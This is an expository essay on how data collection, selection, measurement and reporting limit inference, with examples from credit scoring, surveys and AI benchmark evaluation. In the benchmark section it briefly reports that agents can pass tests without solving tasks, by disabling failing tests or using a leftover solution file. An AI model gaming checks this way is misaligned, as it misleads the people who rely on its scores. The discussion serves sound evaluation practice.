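# How data collection limits what can be inferred, and what this means for evaluating AI systems

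## What stands between the world and a dataset

A dataset records some part of the world, and the process of collecting it determines which cases are included and in what form. That process therefore limits what a reader can infer from the data. The standard illustration comes from the astronomer Arthur Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939), in which an ichthyologist casts a net into the sea and concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. Retellings often give the net two-inch holes. Eddington doesn't state a mesh size, but the story works only if smaller creatures can slip through the net.

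An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which this net cannot catch. The ichthyologist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish." Eddington writes that the two men are talking about different things. The onlooker means everything that lives in the sea, while the ichthyologist means only what his net can catch, and the rule about length is true of everything in that narrower class. A more tactful onlooker then remarks that the ichthyologist could have found this rule more easily by examining the net. Examining the net would not have told him about gills, however. Another haul, perhaps in different waters, may bring up a creature without gills, but no haul with this net can contradict the rule about length, because smaller creatures slip through the mesh.

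Eddington wanted to show that some laws of physics come from the equipment physicists use to observe, but his story has a simpler use for anyone who works with data. The two rules look equally well supported to someone who sees only the catch. Someone who has also seen the net knows that the rule about length would have come out the same however many small creatures the sea held, and that the rule about gills is based only on larger creatures.

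### Four steps from the world to the page

A case passes through four steps before it reaches a reader: it exists, it gets selected, someone measures it, and someone reports the result. The statistician David Hand encountered the effects of these steps in 1984, when a British consumer bank wanted a better scorecard, the formula that predicts from an application form whether a borrower will repay. *So you think you have all the data?* (Hand, 2016) traces how a person reached the bank's file. Someone on the bank's mailing list had to reply to the mailing, the bank had to offer them a loan, and they had to accept it, with further branches for new loans and for loans that closed early. Only at the end did the bank learn whether the person was a "good" or a "bad" borrower.

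Problems can begin with the target population, which is the full set of cases that a conclusion has to cover. For the bank, these are future applicants, none of whom are in the file. Applicants and economic conditions change over the years, as Hand points out, so even a complete record of past borrowers may not represent future applicants.

The selection process is whatever determines which cases enter the data. Hand shows its effect with figures from another dataset, which groups people by the time since their last county court judgment, a court order over an unpaid debt. Among people with a judgment in the past 26 weeks, 22.7% of the whole population were good credit risks, compared with 44.6% of those in the data available for building a scorecard. Among people whose last judgment was more than 312 weeks ago, the shares were 55.6% and 69.2%. Selection raised the apparent rate in every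 group, and most of all in the riskiest. A scorecard built on the selected data would show a gap of 25 percentage points between these two groups, when the real gap was 33.

Selection can also create a difference where none exists. Hand supposes two scorecards, an incumbent and a challenger, that separate good borrowers from bad equally well. On each, the two groups' average scores are 2 points apart. But the bank lends only to people who score above 1 on the incumbent, which removes most of the bad borrowers and leaves those the incumbent wrongly scored high. Among the accepted borrowers, the gap falls to about 0.8 points on the incumbent but only to about 1.1 on the challenger. An analyst who ignores the cut will conclude that the challenger is better.

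A dataset can misrepresent the world without anyone intending it to. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, people sent about 20 million tweets, most of them from Manhattan and few from harder-hit places such as Coney Island and Rockaway. Manhattan had more people and more smartphones, and power cuts elsewhere left phones uncharged. Because the storm damage itself reduced the number of tweets from harder-hit places, a damage map based on tweet counts would understate how badly they were hit.

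Once a case is selected, the measurement process, which includes the test, the grader and the scoring rule, turns it into a value. The bank has to label months of payments "good" or "bad", and a borrower who falls behind and later catches up could get either label, depending on how the bank defines them. Survey researchers have long distinguished measurement error from selection error. *The total survey error framework*, a section of the sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two inferences in any opinion survey, one from a respondent's answers to her attitudes and one from the respondents' attitudes to those of the population. Bad questions or bad sampling can each produce bad estimates, even when the other part of the survey is perfect.

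The reporting rule comes last, when someone who has seen the results decides which to show. Hand cites an analysis of the Cochrane database, a large collection of systematic medical reviews. In analyses of effectiveness, outcomes that favoured the treatment were on average 27% more likely to be included than other outcomes. In analyses of safety, results with no evidence of side effects were on average 78% more likely to be included than results that showed harm. Even if every trial behind such a review was sound, the review could make the treatment look better than it is.

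### Why more data do not cure a bias

To judge how wrong a figure is, one has to know exactly what quantity it is meant to estimate. That quantity is called the estimand. An example is the share of all real requests that an AI model handles correctly. The term is common in clinical trials, and Binette and Reiter (2024) apply it to AI in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*. They ask evaluators to specify four things: the population, how the data are acquired and handled, what is measured on each case, and how the measurements are combined into one number. They complain that machine learning evaluations too often stop at measurement, reporting a score on a test set without stating what it is meant to estimate.

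An estimate can differ from the quantity it is meant to measure because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error is the chance difference between a random sample and the population it comes from, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is systematic error, which collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of requests its AI assistant handles correctly. Half of all requests are short, and the assistant gets 90% of those right. The other half are long, and it gets 60% of those right. The estimand is therefore 75%, but the company doesn't know this. It has only a log, and the logging software keeps every short request but loses three out of four long ones. Short requests therefore make up 80% of the log, and the share of correct answers in it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

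An analyst draws requests at random from the log. The usual 95% margin of sampling error for a share p in a sample of n requests is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If the share in her sample is 84%, the same as in the log, she gets the following.

| Requests sampled | Share correct | Margin of sampling error | 95% interval | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | ±10.2 points | 73.8% to 94.2% | 9 points |
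| 5,000 | 84% | ±1.0 point | 83.0% to 85.0% | 9 points |
| 500,000 | 84% | ±0.1 point | 83.9% to 84.1% | 9 points |

The interval is wide enough to contain the true 75% with 50 requests but not with 5,000, and with 500,000 the analyst is almost certain of a wrong number. She couldn't detect the error from the sampled requests alone. If she knew how the logging software worked, she could count each long request four times and recover the 75% from the same data.

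The best-known real case is the American magazine *Literary Digest*, which predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt in the 1936 presidential election, which Roosevelt won by a landslide. The magazine polled 10 million people, but only 2.3 million answered. Hand argues that Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply because they felt more strongly than his supporters, and rejects as a myth the usual explanation that the magazine polled people with telephones, who leaned Republican. George Gallup's organisation predicted the winner correctly by polling about 50,000 people. A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng shows exactly how many random replies are worth as much as a given number of self-selected ones.

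### One benchmark score, step by step

The numbers that companies and researchers publish about AI result from the same steps. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions and computer code. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an agent as a system that pursues goals autonomously. An agent uses tools such as a web browser, runs in a loop, and decides how to do the task. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

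A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule. People use benchmarks to compare AI models, and the score is usually the share of items a model gets right. The example here is SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. By early 2026, the best scores on it had risen from 40% to over 80% within a year.

The first limit is the choice of tasks. People might want an agent to do any kind of programming, but the benchmark contains only issues, mostly fault reports, from popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It leaves out work in other languages, on a company's private code, or on problems that nobody has written down. Automatic grading narrows the choice further. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine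 can readily score, and possibly away from what they wanted to know.

Then someone runs the model. This is part of the measurement process and involves many choices, including the scaffold, the wording of the instructions, and the amount of computation the model may spend on each item. Evaluators can also change the model's behaviour by accident, by using a faulty configuration or a compressed copy, in ways that are hard to detect from the overall score. The Network therefore advises them to compare early results with published ones before trusting their own.

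Automatic grading can err in both directions, even with a rule that looks as objective as the one in SWE-bench Verified, where a solution passes if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. Anthropic describes tasks in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, that asked the agent to write a script but didn't say where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. An agent could follow the instructions and still fail. In a test about booking flights, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, and the grader marked it as a failure. Agents can also pass without solving the task, for instance by disabling the tests that fail or by finding a solution file left in the test environment.

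When answers are too open-ended for a fixed test, evaluators often use a second language model as the judge, and the judge's habits affect the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Adding items does not correct for a lenient judge. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, for the same reason that the interval in the table narrows around 84%.

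The last step is publishing a number, and even honest data can yield several. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the 98%, while a company whose agent serves customers may care about the 42%. The number also depends on which questions it is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without saying which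 they mean.

As with a bank's loan file or a net full of fish, what we can infer from a benchmark score depends on what we know about the four steps. Some conclusions follow from the score, some follow only with added assumptions, and some do not follow. Suppose a developer reports that its agent scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and describes the scaffold and the run. We can conclude that this agent, in this set-up, wrote code that passed the tests for 80% of these issues. To conclude that it would do about as well on other issues from similar projects, we need an assumption about how the benchmark's issues relate to those others, which is reasonable under some conditions. We can't conclude that the agent could do 80% of a programmer's job, because the benchmark's issues are not a sample of the tasks in that job.

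## Why the same observation can be strong or weak evidence

Suppose a company that sells an AI model shows a customer three tasks that the model completed correctly. The customer is weighing H1, under which the model passes each task with probability 0.8, against H0, under which that probability is 0.5. How strongly the three successes support H1 depends on how the company came to show them.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of the first hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the odds start even and the ratio is 4, they become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

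The customer saw a seller, who follows some reporting rule, present three passes. She didn't pick three tasks and watch the model attempt them. The probabilities in the ratio must therefore be the probabilities of that report, which depend on the seller's rule.

| What the seller does | Probability of the report under H1 | Probability under H0 | Likelihood ratio | Customer's belief in H1, starting from 50% |
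|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws three tasks at random and reports every result | 0.512 | 0.125 | 4.1 | 80% |
| Runs ten tasks and shows three successes whenever there are at least three | 0.9999 | 0.945 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Runs ten tasks and shows every success but no failures | 0.0008 | 0.117 | 0.007 | 0.7% |

If the three tasks are chosen at random, the ratio is 0.8³/0.5³, or about 4.1. A seller who picks three successes out of ten attempts can nearly always find them, even with the weaker model, so the demonstration gives the customer almost no evidence. If the seller shows every success from the ten attempts, three successes mean that the other seven failed, which is strong evidence for H0. A company that tests many versions of a model in private and publishes only the best score follows a rule much like the one in the middle row.

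In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, the strength of the evidence also depends on how the host chooses which door to open. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides $100,000, and the host opens door 2 and reveals an empty room. Suppose the host always opens an empty door that she didn't pick. If the money is behind door 3, he was certain to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3, and the chance that he opened door 2 was one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 to 1 in favour of door 3, and she should switch. But if he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the ratio is 1 and switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, she should stay.

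### Filtered evidence

The topic page *Filtered Evidence* on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the essay that gave the topic its usual form, describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer may make only true statements but can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If every such statement raises the listener's belief that the box holds a diamond, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything.

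Yudkowsky argues that the listener should update on the fact that a speaker following a particular procedure made the statement. He illustrates this with a coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Davis (2019) calculates in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that, starting from even odds, the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89 if the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, and about 0.06 if the speaker reports all the heads and only the heads.

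Davis is more concerned with listeners who are wrong about the procedure. If the seller picked three successes out of ten but the customer thinks he drew three random tasks, she will be 80% confident in H1 when she should be 51% confident. With more material to choose from, the error can be much larger. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time will still produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a speaker could truthfully list just those tails to a listener who thinks he is impartial. Comparing speakers helps if only one of them is selective, but not if the same social or professional pressure leads them all to leave out the same things. Davis concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", and his partial remedy is for people who filter their evidence to tell others how they do it.

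Ignoring every argument from an interested party would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use filtering as an excuse to dismiss any evidence they dislike, and *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) adds that a convincing case is usually harder to make for a false claim than for a true one. For example, suppose the seller lists his successes on the ten tasks one at a time, and the customer knows that he will list all of them. The stronger model succeeds on at least seven tasks 88% of the time, and the weaker model 17% of the time. When the customer hears the seventh success, the ratio is therefore about 5.1 and her belief in H1 is 84%. If the seller then stops, she learns that the model failed the other three tasks, so the ratio drops to 1.7 and her belief to 63%.

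Yudkowsky described this pattern to a reader who thought that belief should fall as soon as a clever arguer starts speaking. He replied that belief should start at its ordinary level, rise as the arguer adds points, and drop sharply when he reaches his conclusion, because the listener then knows that he has no more. If the seller stops at six successes, the ratio is 0.43, so six real successes have lowered the customer's confidence. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, an essay on Gwern.net, uses this effect to explain why a weak argument can rationally make people more confident of the opposite view, since they expected a better argument if one existed.

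### Evidence that could only have come out one way

A reader who doesn't know the exact reporting rule can still ask whether the report could have come out differently. Garrabrant's *Yes Requires the Possibility of No* (2019) gives nine short examples. In one, Harry sees many studies that support a conclusion but stays doubtful because he believes journals and readers favour such studies. In another, Alice looks only for evidence that supports what she wants to believe. She finds some, but never becomes as confident as an even-handed search would have made her if the belief were true.

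The last case is about conservation of expected evidence, the mathematical rule behind the other cases. Before an observation, the beliefs a person might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to end up with each one, must average to her present belief. Garrabrant's George is 80% sure of something and thinks that looking for evidence would probably raise this to 90% but might lower it to 10%. For the average to stay at 80%, the chance of a rise must be seven in eight and of a fall one in eight.

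The rule holds even when one outcome is much more likely than the other. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Abram Demski, stresses that the rule concerns the size of a change as well as its direction, so a small and very probable rise can balance a large and improbable fall. For example, when the seller picks three successes out of ten tasks, a customer whose belief in H1 is 50% has a 97% chance of seeing the demonstration, which raises her belief by 1.4 percentage points. She has a 3% chance of seeing no demonstration, which should lower it to about 0.1%. If the seller ran a thousand tasks, he would almost certainly find three successes, so seeing them would give her almost no evidence.

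The right update is harder to work out when the speaker's rule is unknown. Suppose the customer thinks it equally likely that the seller drew three tasks at random and that he picked three successes from ten tasks. She has to average the probability of the report across the two rules under each hypothesis, then divide, which gives about 0.756/0.535, or 1.4. This is closer to the ratio for picking successes (1.06) than to the ratio for drawing at random (4.1), because a seller who picks his successes is much more likely to present three of them.

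In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that this difficulty has no general solution. To update on both a statement and the fact that a speaker made it, a listener needs to know why the speaker made it. In the worst case, this requires knowing everything the speaker will say in the future, which no listener with finite computing power can work out for every speaker they consider possible. In practice, people have to assume that the speaker follows one of a few simple rules, and their conclusions depend on that assumption being right. Disclosing the rule is so useful because people then don't have to assume it.

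### What people do with signals they cannot see

People often fail to correct for a filter even when they know exactly how it works. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested this at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money by estimating their average. Each participant first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

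In one round the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. Two numbers stayed hidden. The computer would have shown any number above 100, so each hidden number had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70. Counting each as 70 gives an estimate of 110, while the four visible numbers average 130. A control group of 38 people, who saw the same numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, gave a mean estimate of 109.8. The 74 people who had to infer the hidden numbers gave a mean estimate of 119.4.

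Enke measured errors on a scale where 0 is the correct inference and 1 is complete neglect of the hidden numbers. Over all eight rounds, the group with hidden numbers scored 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the control group. This average combines two different ways of answering. About half of the participants who faced hidden numbers followed a stable rule, and 87% of those either made the correct inference or averaged only the numbers on the screen. Very few consistently made a partial correction.

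Participants might have noticed the hidden numbers but found the correction too difficult, or they might not have thought of the hidden numbers at all. Enke's further experiments mostly suggest they didn't think of them. In one version, the computer hid numbers at random, which left no selection to correct for, and many people still averaged only the visible ones. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, although inferring the hidden ones was no harder. Telling participants the true answer after each round didn't help. A short on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut neglect by about half.

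These participants were learning a game with fully stated rules, so their task was easier than the one readers of published results usually face. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, but the experiment gives little reason to expect readers to correct for missing results unless prompted.

### When selection helps the reader

A reader who allows for selection can sometimes learn more from a selected result than from a random one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares two situations. In one, an evaluator sees a random result, which equals the true effect of a treatment plus noise. In the other, a researcher who wants the treatment approved collects several results and shows her the highest, and she knows how many he collected.

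The highest result will be too high on average, but the evaluator can subtract the average excess. The accuracy of the corrected figure then depends on how much the highest result varies from one batch to the next. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The noise in the highest of ten results averages about 1.54, with a standard deviation of about 0.59. The maximum varies this little because very high values are so rare in a normal distribution. After subtracting 1.54, the evaluator has a more accurate figure than a randomly chosen result would give her. The average of all ten results would be more accurate still, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

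Under an exponential distribution, which produces extreme high values more often, selection does harm because it raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 for a random result to about 1.24 for the highest of ten. Di Tillio and colleagues find that the exact boundary between helpful and harmful selection is the Gumbel distribution, where taking the highest of k results adds the natural logarithm of k to the noise and leaves its spread unchanged. The evaluator can subtract log k and learn as much as she would from one random result. The researcher has then spent resources on extra results without gaining anything, and he would be better off if he could commit in advance to collecting only one.

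The AI seller's demonstration does not have this benefit. Each task ends in a pass or a fail, so the best result out of ten is almost always a pass, whichever model he is selling. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that their theorems do not cover noise with only two possible values.

Their favourable results also depend mostly on the evaluator knowing how many results the researcher collected. In the Gumbel case, she should subtract 0.7 if he chose the better of two and 5.3 if he chose the best of 200. If she doesn't know how many he chose from, her uncertainty about the correction adds to the noise. The one exception is that selection can help an evaluator who doesn't suspect it if she is strongly inclined to reject treatments. Inflated results lead her to accept more of them, and the benefit from the extra good treatments can outweigh the harm from the extra bad ones.

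### The dispute over stopping rules

Everyone discussed so far would agree that hidden failures matter, but statisticians disagree about whether an evaluator's plan for when to stop testing affects what her results show, even if she publishes all of them. Suppose she runs a model on twelve tasks and reports nine successes and three failures. She may have planned to run twelve tasks, or to continue until the third failure.

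The evaluator's plan for when to stop testing affects the p-value, which is the probability, if a stated hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model passes half of all tasks. If the evaluator planned to run twelve tasks, the p-value is the chance of nine or more successes in twelve, which is 299/4,096, or 0.073. If she planned to stop at the third failure, it is the chance of needing at least twelve tasks to reach that failure, which is 67/2,048, or 0.033. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the result is statistically significant only under the second plan.

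The likelihood ratio is the same under both plans. If p is the model's success rate, the probability of the result is 220 × p⁹(1 − p)³ under the fixed plan and 55 × p⁹(1 − p)³ under the other. The constants count the possible orders of the results, and there are fewer under the second plan because the last result has to be a failure. They cancel in the ratio, which is 4.4 for H1 (success rate 0.8) against H0 (success rate 0.5).

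According to the likelihood principle, all the information that the data carry about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function, and constants like 220 and 55 don't affect that information, so the evaluator's plan is irrelevant. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces this consequence, known as the stopping rule principle, to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes the statistician L. J. Savage, who recalled that when he heard the idea from Barnard in 1952, he thought it "a scandal that anyone in the profession could advance an idea so patently ...". Savage later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted it.

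The main argument for the principle starts by splitting the probability of the data into two factors. One is the probability of the results, which depends on the model's success rate. The other is the probability that the evaluator would continue after each result and stop when she did. If that decision depended only on the results she had already recorded, or on unrelated matters such as her budget, the second factor is the same under every hypothesis and cancels when the hypotheses are compared. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) uses this argument to show that such stopping rules, which it calls non-informative, are irrelevant. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued similarly that a reader who has the full record already knows when the experiment ended, so the stopping plan adds no information about the quantity in question. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley used the example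 of nine successes and three failures to argue that p-values wrongly depend on results that never occurred.

A story by the statistician John Pratt makes this dependence look absurd. An engineer measures some electron tubes, and every reading is below 100 volts. A statistician then discovers that the meter could not read above 100 and insists on a new analysis. The engineer reassures him that a better meter was ready for any higher readings. When they learn that the better meter was broken that day, the statistician wants to revise the analysis again, although neither the first meter's limit nor the fault in the second could have changed any of the readings.

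Opponents answer that a method should be judged by how often it misleads, and that the plan affects how often it does. Colling and Szűcs (2018), in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis*, simulated a researcher who draws numbers from a population whose true average is zero. The researcher tests whether the average differs from zero after ten numbers, tests again after each further number, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 or after a thousand numbers. In 10,000 repetitions, the researcher wrongly found a difference about 46% of the time, compared with 5% for a single planned test. Half of these false alarms came by about the 56th number. Without an upper limit on how many numbers are drawn, a false alarm is certain eventually.

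The philosopher Deborah Mayo has defended this objection most fully. On her error-statistical view, data support a claim only if they come from a test that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. A researcher who keeps collecting data until she gets the result she wants has not run such a test, even if she publishes all her data. Since a planned experiment with the same data would give the same likelihood function, Mayo concludes that the likelihood function leaves out something that matters to the evidence.

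Bayesians reply that likelihood ratios are harder to inflate in this way than p-values. If H0 is true, the chance that the ratio in favour of a specific rival will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the researcher continues and whatever her stopping rule. This reply is strong when the rival is specific, as with the two hypotheses about the AI model. It is weaker when a Bayesian treats all possible values of an average as equally plausible beforehand. Her 95% intervals then match the conventional ones, and she can always exclude the true value if she keeps collecting data for long enough. The statistician Peter Armitage raised this objection to Savage. Bayesians usually answer that someone who takes zero seriously as a possible value should not start from such a prior.

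The likelihood principle remains disputed despite a formal proof. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived it from two premises that many statisticians accept. The first is that two outcomes of an experiment are equal evidence if they agree on a summary that keeps all the information about the unknown quantity. The second is that, when a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the experiment that is run matters. Birnbaum later gave up the principle because it conflicted with controlling the chance of seriously misleading conclusions. Mayo argues that the proof is invalid, Philip Dawid disputes her criticism, and Greg Gandenberger has published a new proof meant to avoid the objections.

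Gandenberger also narrows the practical disagreement in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017), where he argues that a Bayesian who has to set a policy should care about stopping rules if the policy influences which rules other people choose. For example, a drug regulator might accept that the stopping rule used in a completed trial doesn't affect the evidence from that trial. The regulator could still refuse to announce that it will ignore stopping rules, because companies would then choose the rules that suited them.

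The two sides also worry about an undisclosed stopping rule for different reasons. Mayo's side worries because readers can't calculate the error rate without it, since the p-value of the nine successes could be 0.073, 0.033 or something else. This is a strong argument for publishing the plan before the experiment begins. Supporters of the likelihood principle can judge the evidence without the plan, but only if they have all the results and know that the decision to stop depended on nothing else that bears on the success rate.

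The likelihood argument also fails if the decision depended on results that nobody reported. Suppose the AI seller runs tasks in batches of three until the model passes a whole batch, and then shows only that batch. Either model will eventually pass one, so the likelihood ratio is 1, compared with 4.1 for three tasks drawn at random. If he adds that this was the fifth batch, the customer learns that each of the first four contained at least one failure, and the ratio falls to about 0.4, which favours the weaker model. Mayo would say the unreported batches make the demonstration worthless as a test, because a weak model was bound to pass it. A Bayesian would include those batches in the likelihood, and could safely leave them out only if the selection were what statisticians call ignorable.

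## When selection can be ignored or corrected

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that left some values out of her data. Let y stand for the complete data, including the values that nobody recorded, and m for the pattern of what is missing. Their joint probability is the product of two terms:

P(y, m) = f(y | θ) × g(m | y, φ)

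The term f describes the world, and θ is what the analyst wants to know about it, such as the share of users satisfied with a product. The term g describes the selection process, and φ stands for its settings, such as the response rate of a survey.

The analyst doesn't know the missing part of y, so she has to add up this product over every value that the missing part could have taken. The total is her likelihood. Usually g changes from one possible value to the next, and she can't learn about θ without also modelling g. But if g is the same whatever the missing values are, she can take it outside the sum:

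Likelihood = g(m | recorded values, φ) × Σ f(y | θ)

Only the sum contains θ, so g cancels when she compares two values of θ. The stopping rule cancels for the same reason in the argument for the likelihood principle.

Rubin calls data that meet this condition "missing at random". He also requires θ and φ to be distinct, meaning that the value of one doesn't restrict the value of the other. For a Bayesian, prior beliefs about the two must also be independent. If both conditions hold, selection is ignorable, and the analyst can work with f alone.

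Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data:

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of the pattern doesn't depend on the data at all.
- **Missing at random:** the chance may depend on recorded values but, given those, not on the missing ones.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance depends on the missing values even after the analyst has allowed for everything on record.

Rubin's definition of "missing at random" concerned only the pattern of gaps that actually occurred. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred, often while citing Rubin. The difference once led the statisticians Daniel Heitjan and Peter Diggle to disagree about a complete dataset in which a value's size could have affected whether it went missing. Heitjan said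 the data were missing at random, which was correct under Rubin's definition, and Diggle said they were not, which was correct under the later one.

The narrower definition is enough for Bayesians and for anyone who relies on likelihood ratios. People who judge a method by its long-run error rate need a stronger condition, because they also have to consider which other data might have been missing. The dispute over stopping rules is an example. If an evaluator stops at the third failure, all later tasks are missing for a reason fully recorded in her data.

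### One survey under three selection processes

Suppose a company surveys its 1,000 users. Half are heavy users, of whom 80% are satisfied, and half are light users, of whom 40% are satisfied. The true share of satisfied users is therefore 60%.

If every user has the same 40% chance of replying, the replies are missing completely at random. The company can expect 200 replies from each group, 160 of them satisfied among the heavy users and 80 among the light users. That makes 240 satisfied replies out of 400, or 60%, and the only error is sampling error.

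Now suppose that 60% of heavy users reply but only 20% of light users do. The company gets 300 replies from heavy users, 240 of them satisfied, and 100 from light users, 40 of them satisfied. Of all 400 replies, 280, or 70%, are from satisfied users. If the company knows which group each user belongs to, the data are missing at random, because within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to reply. The company can weight the satisfied share in each group by the group's true size, which gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%.

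Whether data are missing at random depends on what was recorded as well as on how people behave. If the company had not recorded which users are heavy users, the same replies would be missing not at random. Overall, 47% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users reply, and the company could not explain the difference from its records.

Finally, satisfied users may be more likely to reply even within each group. The table compares company A, just described, with company B, where this happens.

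| | Heavy, satisfied | Heavy, dissatisfied | Light, satisfied | Light, dissatisfied | True share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at A | 400 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 60% |
| Reply rate at A | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Users at B | 300 | 200 | 100 | 400 | 40% |
| Reply rate at B | 80% | 30% | 40% | 15% | |
| Replies at either company | 240 | 60 | 40 | 60 | |

Both companies receive the same replies, and weighting by group gives both an estimate of 60%. This is right for A and 20 points too high for B. Neither company can tell from its survey whether its estimate is right.

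The likelihood shows why. Let θ be the share of heavy users who are satisfied. If all heavy users reply at the same rate φ, the likelihood is θ²⁴⁰(1 − θ)⁶⁰ × φ³⁰⁰(1 − φ)²⁰⁰, which is highest at θ = 0.8 whatever φ is. If satisfied users reply at a rate φ₁ and dissatisfied users at a rate φ₂, we can estimate only two products from the data: the share of heavy users who are satisfied and reply, θφ₁ = 0.48, and the share who are dissatisfied and reply, (1 − θ)φ₂ = 0.12. These two equations can't determine the three unknowns θ, φ₁ and φ₂. For example, 0.48 is 0.8 × 0.6 at A and 0.6 × 0.8 at B.

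A larger survey of the same kind would only measure the two products more precisely. To tell the cases apart, the company needs information from outside the replies. It could, for example, telephone a random sample of the 600 users who didn't reply and keep calling until nearly everyone in the sample had answered. At A, 53% of the 600 are satisfied, and at B only 20%, so even a small sample would probably be enough to tell A from B.

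The recorded data can rule out the most convenient assumption, that replies are missing completely at random. Reply rates of 60% and 20% in two large groups would do so. But no test on the recorded data alone can establish that replies are missing at random, so the analyst has to argue for that from what she knows about the selection process. If Hand is right that Roosevelt's opponents answered the *Literary Digest* because they felt more strongly, weighting the replies by age or income would not have removed that part of the error.

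An evaluator faces the same three cases when some of an AI agent's runs produce no result. If a power cut ended the runs, she can drop them. If long tasks crash more often, but for reasons unrelated to how well the agent was doing, she can drop the crashed runs and weight the remaining ones by task length. If runs crash because the agent is stuck, dropping them removes failures and raises the score. A similar problem arises when developers withhold tasks from an experiment because they expect AI to help most with those tasks.

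### Weighting and overlap

Inverse probability weighting makes the same correction by weighting each reply by one divided by its probability of entering the data. A light user with a 20% chance of replying counts as five users, and a heavy user with a 60% chance counts as 1.67. The weighted number of satisfied users is 240/0.6 + 40/0.2 = 600 out of 1,000. The same method would correct the faulty request log.

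The method works when the probabilities are right and account for everything that affects both selection and the outcome. Analysts who designed the sample know these probabilities, but other analysts have to estimate them from recorded characteristics. A reply rate estimated for a whole group can't correct for different reply rates within it. At company B, 20% of light users reply, but the correct weights would be 1/0.4 for satisfied light users and 1/0.15 for dissatisfied ones. The company can't calculate those weights without knowing how many users of each kind it has.

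Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target population must have some chance of entering the data. If light users never reply, reweighting the heavy users' replies cannot show what light users think. The company can then limit its report to heavy users or make an assumption about light users.

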